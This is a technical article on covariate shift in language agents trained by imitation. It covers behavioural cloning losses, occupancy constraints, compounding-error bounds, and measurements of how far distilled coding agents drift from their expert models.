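# Covariate shift in language agents trained by imitation, and occupancy constraints as a remedy

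## How language agents are trained to imitate experts

A language agent is a language model that acts over many turns. It issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result, and chooses its next action based on what it has read so far. Such agents fix software bugs, shop on websites and answer questions using a search engine. A common way to build one is to record an expert, either a person or a stronger model, doing these tasks, and then train a second model, the learner, to predict the expert's actions. Researchers call this behavioural cloning (BC). For language models, it means supervised fine-tuning on the expert's transcripts.

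The method's weakness is that the transcripts cover only situations the expert encountered. A learner that makes a mistake the expert would not have made can end up in a situation the training data doesn't cover, and nothing in its training bears directly on what to do there. This mismatch is called covariate shift. One proposed remedy, an occupancy constraint, penalises the learner for reaching situations the expert does not reach, as well as for acting differently from the expert. The main alternative keeps the same training method but collects expert labels for the situations the learner reaches.

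The problem has been known for almost as long as the method. In 1988 Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, described a small neural network that steered a van from camera images after training on 1,200 simulated road pictures. He warned that a network trained on human driving would also need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake. Two years later he trained the network on a human driver's steering and explained, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to recover from being off-centre. He therefore used software to shift and rotate each camera image into 14 extra ones, as if the van stood askew, and to calculate the steering that would straighten it. With these extra images, about five minutes of human driving was enough to train the network. There is no comparable formula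 for turning the transcript of a good bug fix into one that has gone slightly wrong and supplying the right next command.

Researchers were late to apply behavioural cloning to language models. A few groups fine-tuned models for web navigation in 2021 and 2022, but most early agents were off-the-shelf models working from a prompt. In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) argued for fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small model, on 500 transcripts of GPT-4 successfully answering questions with Google search, and its score on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, rose from 14.8 to 26.2 percent.

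### One task, turn by turn

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript of an agent working on yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. The agent is given a user's complaint that the setting for files yamllint should skip accepts a single string but not a list. The agent is a 32-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 2,000 transcripts of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

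In its first turn, the agent lists the project's Python files. It then searches the code for the word "ignore", searches for the pattern-matching library behind the setting, and opens config.py and linter.py. A competent engineer might well do the same. After that, the agent reads cli.py, linter.py and config.py in blocks of 50 lines, then goes back to linter.py and config.py. Twice it asks for lines beyond the end of a file and gets an error. The fault is in lines 114 to 119 of config.py, which have been in the transcript since the fourth turn, but after 29 turns the agent has not made any edits.

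At that point the researchers handed the task and its history to Claude. Claude read the last two blocks of config.py, found the fault, wrote a script that reproduced the error, and changed the code in two places. After a long stretch of testing and further edits, the project's own tests passed. A run like this, from instruction to end, is called a rollout, and on bug-fixing tasks it can take up to 80 turns.

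### The task as a Markov decision process

The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$. At turn $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t \in \mathcal{S}$ and takes an action $a_t \in \mathcal{A}$, which here is a whole message, including its reasoning and command. The transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The horizon $T$ is the number of turns, so $t$ runs from 0 to $T-1$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert's policy is $\pi_E$ and the learner's is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights.

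One might expect the state in the yamllint task to be the condition of the code. For a language agent it is normally the whole transcript, because that is the model's input. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, build it up turn by turn:

$$s_0 = x, \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t),$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $o_t$ is the environment's reply. The definition takes care of a technical worry. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and an agent that sees a few files at a time does not see everything that matters. With the full history as the state, the condition holds by construction. The price is that two different pasts can never lead to the same state, which turns out to matter a good deal for occupancy constraints.

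Some agents see only part of their interaction history. The web agent in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) keeps all its earlier responses but only the newest page, because the text description of a single page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

### The behavioural cloning loss

Given a set $\mathcal{D}_E$ of expert transcripts $\tau$, behavioural cloning minimises

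$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}_E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The loss is low when the learner gives high probability to the expert's action in each state the expert visited. The log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a single pass through a transcript trains the learner on every action in it.

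A transcript also holds text that no policy wrote, such as file listings and error messages. Trainers leave this text in the input but mask it out of the sum. It made up about 45 percent of the 50,000 command-line transcripts used by Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Mask the Environment*. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says trainers should never remove the mask, because a model should not learn to predict a search engine's output as if it were the model's own choice.

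The loss mask looks stricter than supervised fine-tuning requires, though it remains the convention. Zhang and colleagues trained models with and without it and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark. On a single attempt, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.4 percent of the tasks without the mask and 4.5 percent with it. An 8-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse without the mask, solving 7.9 percent compared with 9.2 percent. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the smaller model did better without the mask, solving 7.2 percent compared with 5.6 percent, while the larger model still did worse.

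Much of the appeal of behavioural cloning is practical. Training runs offline, on a file of transcripts rather than in a live environment. As Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, every token of every action provides a training signal, whereas reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, typically provides one success-or-failure score for a whole rollout. Behavioural cloning is also cheap. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) produced a 32-billion-parameter coding agent by supervised fine-tuning alone for about $2,000, including the cost of data. They estimate that matching one system trained by reinforcement learning costs a twenty-sixth as much as that system did. Their agent solved 49.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They also note that a learner seldom performs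 much better than its expert.

### Covariate shift

Let $d^{\pi}(s)$ be the distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ reaches. Behavioural cloning trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ on states from the expert's distribution $d^{\pi_E}$, but once deployed, $\pi_\theta$ reaches states from its own distribution $d^{\pi_\theta}$. Covariate shift is the difference between these two distributions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it among the primary obstacles to trusting a cloned policy.

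The behaviour cloning (BC) loss cannot correct a policy's mistakes in states the expert never visits, because those states have zero weight in the average. Two policies that agree in every state the expert visits have identical BC losses, even if they do opposite things everywhere else. A policy with a perfect score could therefore behave in any way off the expert's path.

A language model will usually do something plausible in such states, because its weights are shared across all states and carry what it learned in pretraining. Shi and colleagues' description of a model that picks random actions is therefore an overstatement for language models. The yamllint agent's choice to read source files was plausible, but it kept reading them because it hadn't been trained to get out of that loop.

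Agents sometimes learn to recover from errors by imitating expert transcripts that were not designed for this purpose. When Chen and colleagues made the search tool return "None" half the time, a prompted GPT-3.5 lost about 34 percent of its score, while one fine-tuned on GPT-4's transcripts lost only 14 percent. The researchers guess that those transcripts contained poor searches along with sensible reactions to them.

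Lauffer and colleagues observe that covariate shift can arise in a language agent in two ways. The environment can drift away from anything in the expert's data, and so can the agent's own text, which the agent reads back as input at every turn. The yamllint case is a clean example of drift in the text. The agent had not changed any of the code, so the project was exactly as the expert would have found it at the start, and the entire shift was in the transcript.

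### Occupancy measures

To penalise a learner for where it ends up, one needs a description of where it goes. The occupancy measure supplies it. In the normalised, finite-horizon form that Shi and colleagues use,

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi), \qquad w_t = \frac{\gamma^t}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}}.$$

A policy's occupancy measure describes how often it visits each state-action pair over many runs, with a visit at turn $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$ and the weights rescaled to sum to one. For tasks without an end, the rescaled weight $w_t$ is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this version in *Correlated Proxies*. They also explain that the measure is useful because a policy's expected return, suitably normalised, is the average reward under its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore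 have the same expected return, whatever the reward.

Suppose an agent has three turns to buy a product. It searches from the home page, opens one of the results, and presses "buy". For simplicity, let the state be the current page and let $\gamma = 1/2$. The powers of $\gamma$ are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and dividing these by their sum, 7/4, gives the three turns weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The expert opens the wrong product in 1 of every 100 tasks, and the learner in 10 of every 100. Both then buy the product they opened.

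| State and action | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Home page, search | 0.5714 | 0.5714 |
| Results, open right product | 0.2829 | 0.2571 |
| Results, open wrong product | 0.0029 | 0.0286 |
| Right product's page, buy | 0.1414 | 0.1286 |
| Wrong product's page, buy | 0.0014 | 0.0143 |

On the wrong product's page the learner and the expert behave identically. The learner is just there ten times as often.

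### Divergences and the two kinds of constraint

A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Here, $p$ is the expert's distribution and $q$ is the learner's. The last column gives the value of each formula for the occupancy measures above, using natural logarithms.

| Divergence | Formula | Large when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $\sum p \log (p/q)$ | the learner rarely does what the expert often does | 0.031 |
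| Reverse KL | $\sum q \log (q/p)$ | the learner often does what the expert rarely does | 0.062 |
| Chi-squared | $\sum (q-p)^2/p$ | as for reverse KL, but growing with the ratio $q/p$ and not its logarithm | 0.351 |

Forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages over the expert's samples, and reverse KL averages over the learner's. If the expert never opened the wrong product, forward KL would be only 0.045 and both of the others would be infinite. When a learner cannot copy everything the expert does, minimising forward KL tends to spread it over all the expert's habits, while minimising reverse KL tends to concentrate it on some of them. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that the behavioural cloning loss is, up to a constant, the forward KL between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged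 over the expert's states.

Training methods use divergences as penalties that tie the learner to some other policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model. This may be the expert, but is often the learner's own BC-trained starting point. An action constraint compares the two policies' choices state by state, commonly in the states the learner visits:

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_\theta}}\left[ D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right].$$

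An occupancy constraint compares the distributions of everything the two policies visit:

$$\beta\, D\big(d^{\pi_\theta} \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big).$$

Here $D$ is any of the divergences and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The shopping example shows how the two constraints differ. This calculation uses reverse KL, with the expert as the reference and $\beta = 1$. The policies differ only on the results page, where the divergence between their action probabilities is 0.144. The action constraint multiplies this by the weight of that one turn, 2/7, for a penalty of 0.041. The occupancy constraint multiplies it by 3/7, for a penalty of 0.062, because it also counts the learner's excess visits to the wrong product's page. In a longer task, the mistake would keep adding to the occupancy penalty for as long as it kept the learner in the wrong place, though a click on "back" could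 stop this.

Shi and colleagues argue that an occupancy constraint favours actions that bring the learner back to states on the expert's path. An action constraint only requires the learner to copy the reference model, which may do just as badly in an unfamiliar state. The argument is most convincing when each state is a web page and the agent can return to an earlier one. If the state is the whole transcript, a wrong click remains part of it even after the agent goes back. Occupancy constraints are also harder to use in practice. The BC loss needs only a file of expert transcripts, but an occupancy measure depends on which states the learner visits, so a training method has to run the learner to observe them or find a way to avoid doing so.

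## Why small imitation errors can grow with the length of a task

An imitation error can do damage beyond the turn in which it occurs. If it couldn't, running the learner during training would not be worth the time and money. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the damage from a cloned policy's errors, and this bound grows with the square of the task's length. Later work has narrowed that result considerably, and some of it concerns the same loss used to train language models.

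### The quadratic bound

Suppose every turn has a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total cost over $T$ turns. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The proof turns on the moment when the learner first departs from the expert. Take a deterministic expert, and imagine expert and learner working on the same task side by side, with the environment replying identically to identical actions. Up to the first departure they are in the same state, and it is one the expert visits. So the chance that the first departure falls on turn $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that turn. After that, the training error gives no information about what the learner will do. At worst, turn $t$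 and every later turn cost 1 where the expert would have paid nothing, which makes $T-t$ turns in all. Summing over the possible turns gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\epsilon_t\,(T-t) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of turns on which the agent can make a mistake, and the other from the number of turns a single mistake can affect. With an error rate of 0.01 and 50 turns, the bound allows 25 turns' worth of extra cost. If each mistake affected only its own turn, the bound would be 0.5.

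*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) adds that the bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow as $T^2$ in some problems. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a similar problem in practice, with a learner that steered a car in a racing game after training on a person's driving. Its errors on held-out images were close to its training errors, so it had not merely memorised the data, and its linear form was adequate for the task. It still failed three or four times per lap, and adding more demonstration data did not fix this.

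### Recovery in a two-state chain

The proof assumes that a learner that has left the expert's path never gets back. A chain with two states, on the path and off it, makes it easy to see how much depends on this. On each turn a learner on the path slips off with probability $\epsilon$, and a learner off the path returns with probability $\rho$. If $p_t$ is the probability of being off the path after $t$ turns, then $p_0 = 0$ and

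$$p_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,p_t + \epsilon\,(1-p_t).$$

The expected number of turns that end off the path is the sum of $p_1$ through $p_T$. The table shows this sum for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

| Turns in the task | Bound, $T^2\epsilon$ | No recovery | 0.2 chance of recovery per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.25 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 25 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 400 | 114.3 | 9.3 |

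In the 50-turn task, a learner that cannot recover spends about 10.9 turns off the path, and one with a 0.2 chance of recovery per turn spends about 2.2. The growth is different too. Going from 25 turns to 50 multiplies the time off the path by 3.6 without recovery. With recovery it roughly doubles, because a slip lasts five turns on average however long the task is. (The bound of 400 for a 200-turn task is of course vacuous, since no turn can cost more than 1.)

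In the 50-turn task, a small chance of recovery reduces the time off the path about as much as halving the error rate. Halving the error rate to 0.005 without recovery cuts that time to 5.9 turns, while keeping the error rate at 0.01 and adding a 0.05 chance of recovery per turn cuts it to 5.8. The error rate on the expert's states does not measure $\rho$, so two learners with identical error rates there can drift by very different amounts.

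Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Trained on correct sequences, it has an error rate of $\epsilon$. Fed its own output, it makes an expected

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}\right]$$

mistakes. This is the same chain with $\rho = \epsilon$: the model gets back to the right sequence only by making a second mistake that happens to undo the first. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$ the formula gives 9.4 mistakes, barely better than no recovery.

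Bagnell therefore suggests reading $T$ in the bound as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions in the task. A 200-turn task made up of 20 separate ten-turn errands behaves more like a ten-turn task, provided mistakes in one errand don't affect the others.

Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. They prove that a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches has a total cost at most $uT\epsilon$ higher than the expert's. If the expert can always get back on course within a few turns, even if the learner cannot, $u$ stays small and this bound grows in proportion to $T$. Behavioural cloning does not have this guarantee, because it controls the error rate only on the states the expert reaches. The yamllint task was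 recoverable in this sense, since Claude soon found the fault that the learner had missed.

### What demonstrations and expert queries can guarantee

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given and doesn't specify how far a particular number of transcripts can reduce it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that on Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, behavioural cloning matches the expert exactly after seeing a single expert run.

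So they looked for limits that hold for every method. Their setting is tabular, meaning that there is a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$ and nothing learned about one state carries over to another. The learner may also need a different rule at each turn. Given $n$ runs of a deterministic expert, behavioural cloning falls short of the expert's total reward by at most about

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{n}.$$

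The learner copies the expert wherever it has seen the expert act, which leaves an error rate of about $|\mathcal{S}|/n$. The quadratic bound multiplies this rate by $T^2$, so a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. In the worst case, no other method improves on this by more than a constant factor.

Access to the expert does not help in the worst case either. The same limit applies to a learner that acts in the environment for $n$ runs and may ask the expert what to do along the way. After those runs some states remain that the learner has never reached. It knows neither what the expert would do there nor where any action would lead, so it has to guess, and Rajaraman and colleagues construct problems in which a wrong guess is expensive for the rest of the run. This applies to DAgger, the best-known method that collects expert labels on the learner's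 own states. (A learner that knows in advance how the environment responds to every action can beat the limit, by a factor of at least $\sqrt{T}$.)

This result is limited in scope because queries do help tabular learners on problems where mistakes are recoverable, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* If the expert can recover from any single wrong action with an added loss of at most $\mu$, the dependence on length drops from $T^2$ to $\mu T$. The hard cases for expert queries are problems where even the expert can't recover from a mistake.

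The tabular limit is also of little use for understanding language agents. When the state is a whole transcript, almost every state is new, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is larger than any dataset could cover. If the formula applied literally, learning would be impossible. Language models do learn from transcripts, because they use the same weights in every state, and a theory of how they fail has to account for that.

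### A guarantee on whole transcripts

Foster and colleagues provide such a theory. They analyse behavioural cloning with log loss, defined in the previous section, and find a guarantee that need not grow with the horizon.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The training data are $n$ independent runs of the expert. The set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner could become contains the expert's policy exactly, a condition called realisability. The total reward of a run lies between 0 and some number $R$. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

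$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon does not appear in the bound. It can still affect the bound through $R$, if each turn earns its own reward, or through $|\Pi|$, if longer tasks need a larger set of policies. For a task scored pass or fail once at the end, $R$ is 1. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 expert runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 8.5 percentage points, whether the task takes five turns or 500.

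A stochastic expert, one that may act differently on two visits to the same state, is harder to copy, and the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ rather than $1/n$. Most language agents fall into this case because the expert usually samples its tokens. The table shows how the number of expert runs needed for a fixed shortfall depends on the horizon, assuming $|\Pi|$ does not change with the horizon.

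| Reward | Deterministic expert | Stochastic expert |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 for the whole run | no growth with $T$ | no growth with $T$ |
| Up to 1 for each turn | grows with $T$ | grows with $T^2$ in the worst case |

The growth in the bottom right entry improves to linear if no single action changes the expert's expected total reward by more than a constant. This condition is again a form of recoverability.

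This is consistent with the quadratic bound being tight because the two results hold different things fixed. Minimising log loss over transcripts amounts to finding the policy under which the complete transcripts are most likely, since the environment's own probabilities are the same for every policy. Standard statistical results then bound the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over complete runs. For a deterministic expert, that distance controls $q$, the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run. Until the first departure, the two are in the same states, so $q$ is the same whether one checks the learner on the expert's runs or on its own. The change from the expert's states to the learner's, which is the source of difficulty in covariate shift, therefore does not increase $q$.

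A learner that departs with probability $q$ loses at most $Rq$. The older analysis bounds $q$ by $T\epsilon$, and with a reward of up to 1 per turn, so that $R = T$, this again gives $T^2\epsilon$. Both results are therefore correct, but the quadratic bound assumes a fixed error rate per turn as the task gets longer, whereas under Foster and colleagues' assumptions the data keep $q$ fixed. A learner with $q = 0.1$ that makes one mistake in each bad run has an error rate of 0.002 per turn in a 50-turn task and 0.001 in a 100-turn task. Longer transcripts contain more actions to learn from, which helps if one set of weights covers every turn. With a separate policy for each turn, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$, and the quadratic growth of the tabular case would return.

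The formula is useful for showing how its terms scale, but not for predicting an actual agent's score. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that the bound would require trillions of transcripts.

Foster and colleagues tested how a learner's shortfall relative to its expert changes with task length, using the same architecture for both. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they varied the length from 50 to 500 steps, and the shortfall stayed about the same or, in the game, shrank somewhat. In a third test, closer to language, a small transformer had to complete strings of brackets so that every open bracket closed in the right order, and the shortfall grew with the length of the string. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer strings, and the size of the expert's weights, a rough measure of complexity, also grew.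 The explanation is plausible, but people training agents for long tasks still face the problem. Fixing a bug over 80 turns requires more memory and planning than fixing one over eight, so it resembles the bracket task more than the walking task.

The result also means that, even on problems where mistakes are easy to repair, no method that queries the expert interactively improves on log-loss cloning for every realisable policy class. Querying can still help for particular classes. Foster and colleagues construct a two-turn task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule. A learner restricted to transcripts has to master that rule. A learner that can query the expert may get the first action wrong, learn the simple correction on the second turn, and match the expert after a handful of runs. They call the example somewhat contrived, but a coding agent could plausibly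 face the same situation when an expert's first guess is too hard to imitate but a bad guess is easy to undo.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Realisability is the assumption most likely to fail. Bagnell considers it generally far too strict. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on transcripts from a much larger one may be unable to reproduce the larger model's behaviour with any setting of its weights. An agent whose input omits old web pages cannot copy an expert whose choices depended on them.

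Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this case, known as misspecification, and give the distillation of a strong teacher into a weaker student as an example. They measure the distance between two distributions over complete outputs by the squared Hellinger distance, $D_H^2 = \sum(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. They then ask how much worse the trained model is than the best one available to it:

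$$D_H^2(\text{trained model}, \text{expert}) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\pi, \text{expert}) \;+\; \text{an error that vanishes with more data}.$$

If $C$ were 1, training would eventually find the best student. For log loss, $C$ grows in proportion to the length of the output, and more data does not reduce it. $C$ also grows with $\log W$, where $W$ is the largest factor by which the expert's probability for a token can exceed a student's.

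The proof uses a choice between two students. Suppose that outputs are 100 tokens long, and that the expert writes only b's on a rare prompt, which comes up once in 1,000 times, and only a's on all others. Student A is perfect except on the rare prompt, where it gives each correct token a probability of one half and so almost never gets the whole output right. Student B is perfect except on a more common kind of prompt, which makes up 6.9 percent of the total. On those prompts, it gets the first token wrong one time in five and the rest right.

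Student A fails on 0.1 percent of prompts and student B on about 1.4 percent, so A is the better choice, but log loss selects B. Student A's loss is $100\log 2$ on each rare prompt, because all 100 tokens are uncertain, and averages 0.069 per prompt. Student B's loss comes from a single token and averages 0.015. Log loss includes every poor token in an output, even though the output has already failed after the first one. In the 1,000-token version of the example, the more common prompts make up 69 percent of the total, and training selects a student that fails on 14 percent of all prompts, although the one that fails on 0.1 percent is still available.

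Using a different loss does not rule this out if the loss is still added up token by token. Rohatgi and colleagues show that any such method has a worst case in which $C$ grows at least in proportion to the length, as do some interactive methods that train one turn at a time. Their construction for this general result is less worrying than the example of the two students, because the best available model in it is only $2^{-T}$ away from the expert. For 50 tokens that is about $10^{-15}$, so an error 50 times as large is still negligible.

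In principle, a method that compares the probabilities that pairs of models give to entire outputs keeps $C$ constant. But it requires searching for the model that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large networks. For a simplified family of next-token models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can keep $C$ nearly constant as length increases, assuming a certain cryptographic problem is hard. They leave open whether an efficient method could make $C$ grow more slowly, for example with the square root of the length.

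Foster and colleagues show that log loss keeps its horizon-free guarantee if the best student is close to the expert, as measured by chi-squared divergence over complete runs with the student's probabilities in the denominator. Student A fails this test by a wide margin because it assigns a probability of $2^{-100}$ to an output that the expert sometimes produces. A weaker student whose output probabilities are only slightly more spread out than the expert's might pass. The risk is greatest when the student almost rules out something the expert does, which could happen when the expert knows a technique that the student has never learned.

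These are worst cases, so small models distilled from large ones may not get worse in this way, but a low log loss alone doesn't rule it out.

### Does a constant error per token doom long outputs?

According to a popular argument, language models must fail at long tasks. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, then $n$ tokens are all correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1 percent, an output of 500 tokens would be entirely correct 0.7 percent of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues list LeCun (2023) among those who have speculated that such error growth is a fundamental limitation.

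The arithmetic matches the two-state chain with $\rho = 0$. It gives the probability of never having left the path, and it assumes that a wrong token is fatal. But an agent that misspells a file name gets an error message and can try again, and in the chain, even occasional recovery quickly changes the outcome. A departure from the expert is also not necessarily a mistake, since a perfect copy of a stochastic expert would often choose different words from those in a given transcript and do just as well.

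The formula also treats errors as independent. If a model has an average error rate of 1 percent per token, but all the errors fall in the 5 percent of tasks it doesn't understand, it completes the other 95 percent without error, however long they are.

The weakest assumption is that $e$ stays constant as outputs get longer. When the learner can represent the expert, log-loss training on complete transcripts bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, so the error per token has to fall as the length grows. Shen and colleagues' cloned coding agent solved about half the tasks in its benchmark. If each run took 10,000 tokens, the formula would match that score only if $e$ were 0.00007. An $e$ that low is possible, but the formula does not predict what $e$ would be at 20,000 tokens.

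Part of the argument's appeal may come from robotics, where errors can compound exponentially. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, discuss proofs that this happens in continuous control even when the expert's behaviour is stable, meaning that small disturbances to it die out. They contrast this with discrete settings such as language, where the growth is polynomial or absent. A robot arm's learned movement is never exactly the expert's, so the two diverge from the first step, and the learner's own reactions can amplify a tiny discrepancy at every step after that. A language agent can issue exactly the command that the expert would have issued, so it can remain in the same states as the expert until it first chooses a different command.

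The argument still has some force when a learner is too weak to match its expert or its training stops too early. Foster and colleagues' guarantee allows for imperfect training, but it depends on the total shortfall in log loss over the whole transcript. If a model remains a fixed amount worse than the best possible at every token, that total grows with the transcript's length, and the guarantee weakens in proportion. A small model trained to imitate a large one may well be unable to eliminate this per-token shortfall, though generating text token by token does not make it inevitable.

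## How far trained language agents drift from their experts

The bounds in the previous section don't show how far real agents drift or how much the drift hurts their performance. The idea that covariate shift harms a language agent involves three claims: its transcripts diverge from the expert's, the divergence makes it act worse, and tasks fail as a result. Researchers have measured the divergence directly in BC-trained agents, but most of the evidence for the other two claims comes from general-purpose models tested on histories that someone else wrote or altered.

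### The distance between transcripts

Lauffer and colleagues compared two BC-trained coding agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked 10 bug-fixing problems at random and generated 50 rollouts per model, with little randomness in the sampling. At each turn they passed the whole transcript so far to an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers (here 4,096 of them) so that similar texts get similar lists. They then fitted Gaussian distributions to groups of ten transcripts from each model and calculated the Fréchet distance between learner and expert,

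$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of a Gaussian and $\Sigma$ its covariance. The distance is zero when the two Gaussians coincide, and it grows as their centres move apart or their spreads come to differ.

For both learners, the distance fell until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising steadily. The curve was similar when measured with KL divergence.

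Ten transcripts are far too few to estimate a Gaussian accurately in 4,096 dimensions, so even two samples from the same model would be some distance apart. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also compared random subsets of the expert's rollouts with each other. The distance between these subsets stayed very low throughout, so neither sampling noise nor the growing length of the transcripts explains the rise.

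The curve doesn't show whether the difference is harmful. A learner also moves away from the expert if it explains itself at greater length or reads the same files in another order. Because each embedding covers the entire history, an early difference affects every later measurement. Only unfinished runs reach the late turns, so if the learner's longest runs are mostly loops and the expert's are mostly careful testing, the average distance could go up without any single run drifting further. Comparing two equally good experts would give some idea of how much distance is harmless.

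### Divergence in the next action

Li and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter learner once on each of 100 coding tasks and calculated, token by token, the reverse KL divergence between its probabilities and those of its 30-billion-parameter expert. They measured this in states the learner itself reached, which the BC loss does not cover. During BC training, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126.

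They attribute the rebound to covariate shift, but overfitting seems about as plausible. The learner trained on only 684 transcripts, three times each, and the later passes may have made it worse everywhere, including in the expert's states. Measuring the same divergence on fresh expert transcripts would help decide between them. If it stayed low on those while rising on the learner's own, covariate shift would be the likelier cause. The rebound also had little visible effect on results, as the learner's score on a 100-task test fell by one task.

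A figure like 0.10 is an average per token, so it adds up to 20 over a 200-token action. This means that the learner typically gives its own action about $e^{20}$, or 500 million, times the probability that the expert gives it. Much of this gap could come from differences in phrasing. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) points out that a teacher and a student may favour different valid continuations, and a token-level divergence counts this as disagreement even if both issue the same command.

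Li and colleagues' figure pools all the turns of a run, so it can't show whether the disagreement grows over the run. Two other papers examined this in learners trained by on-policy distillation, where the learner acts and the expert scores each token the learner writes. *TCOD* (2026) found that the divergence grew with the turn number on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the expert assigned steadily lower probability to the learner's text as a transcript went on, and that longer training didn't reduce this effect.

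Both papers describe drift that builds up over the run. But divergence grew even under on-policy distillation, which removes most of the covariate shift by training the learner on states it reaches itself. Growing divergence is therefore weak evidence that the states missing from BC's training data cause the drift. Later turns may be harder, or the expert may be less reliable on them because it is judging a history it would never have produced. *SAGE-OPD* also raises this second possibility, and if it is right, some of the late disagreement reflects the expert's errors.

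### Loops and other failures

Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the SWE-bench Verified failures of the learner that got stuck on yamllint. The published percentages are consistent with 324 judged failures, 69 of which ended without a patch. GPT-5 attributed 40 of those 69 to loops, 17 to misused tools and 12 to an overlong context. Loops account for 58 percent of the runs without a patch but only about one in eight of all failures. Most failed runs did produce a patch, usually one that contained a wrong solution or did not follow the instructions.

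After training on 3,000 more expert transcripts, the learner had about 28 failures from loops instead of 40. Ordinary BC data evidently prevented some of these failures, even though it contains no states from the learner's own runs.
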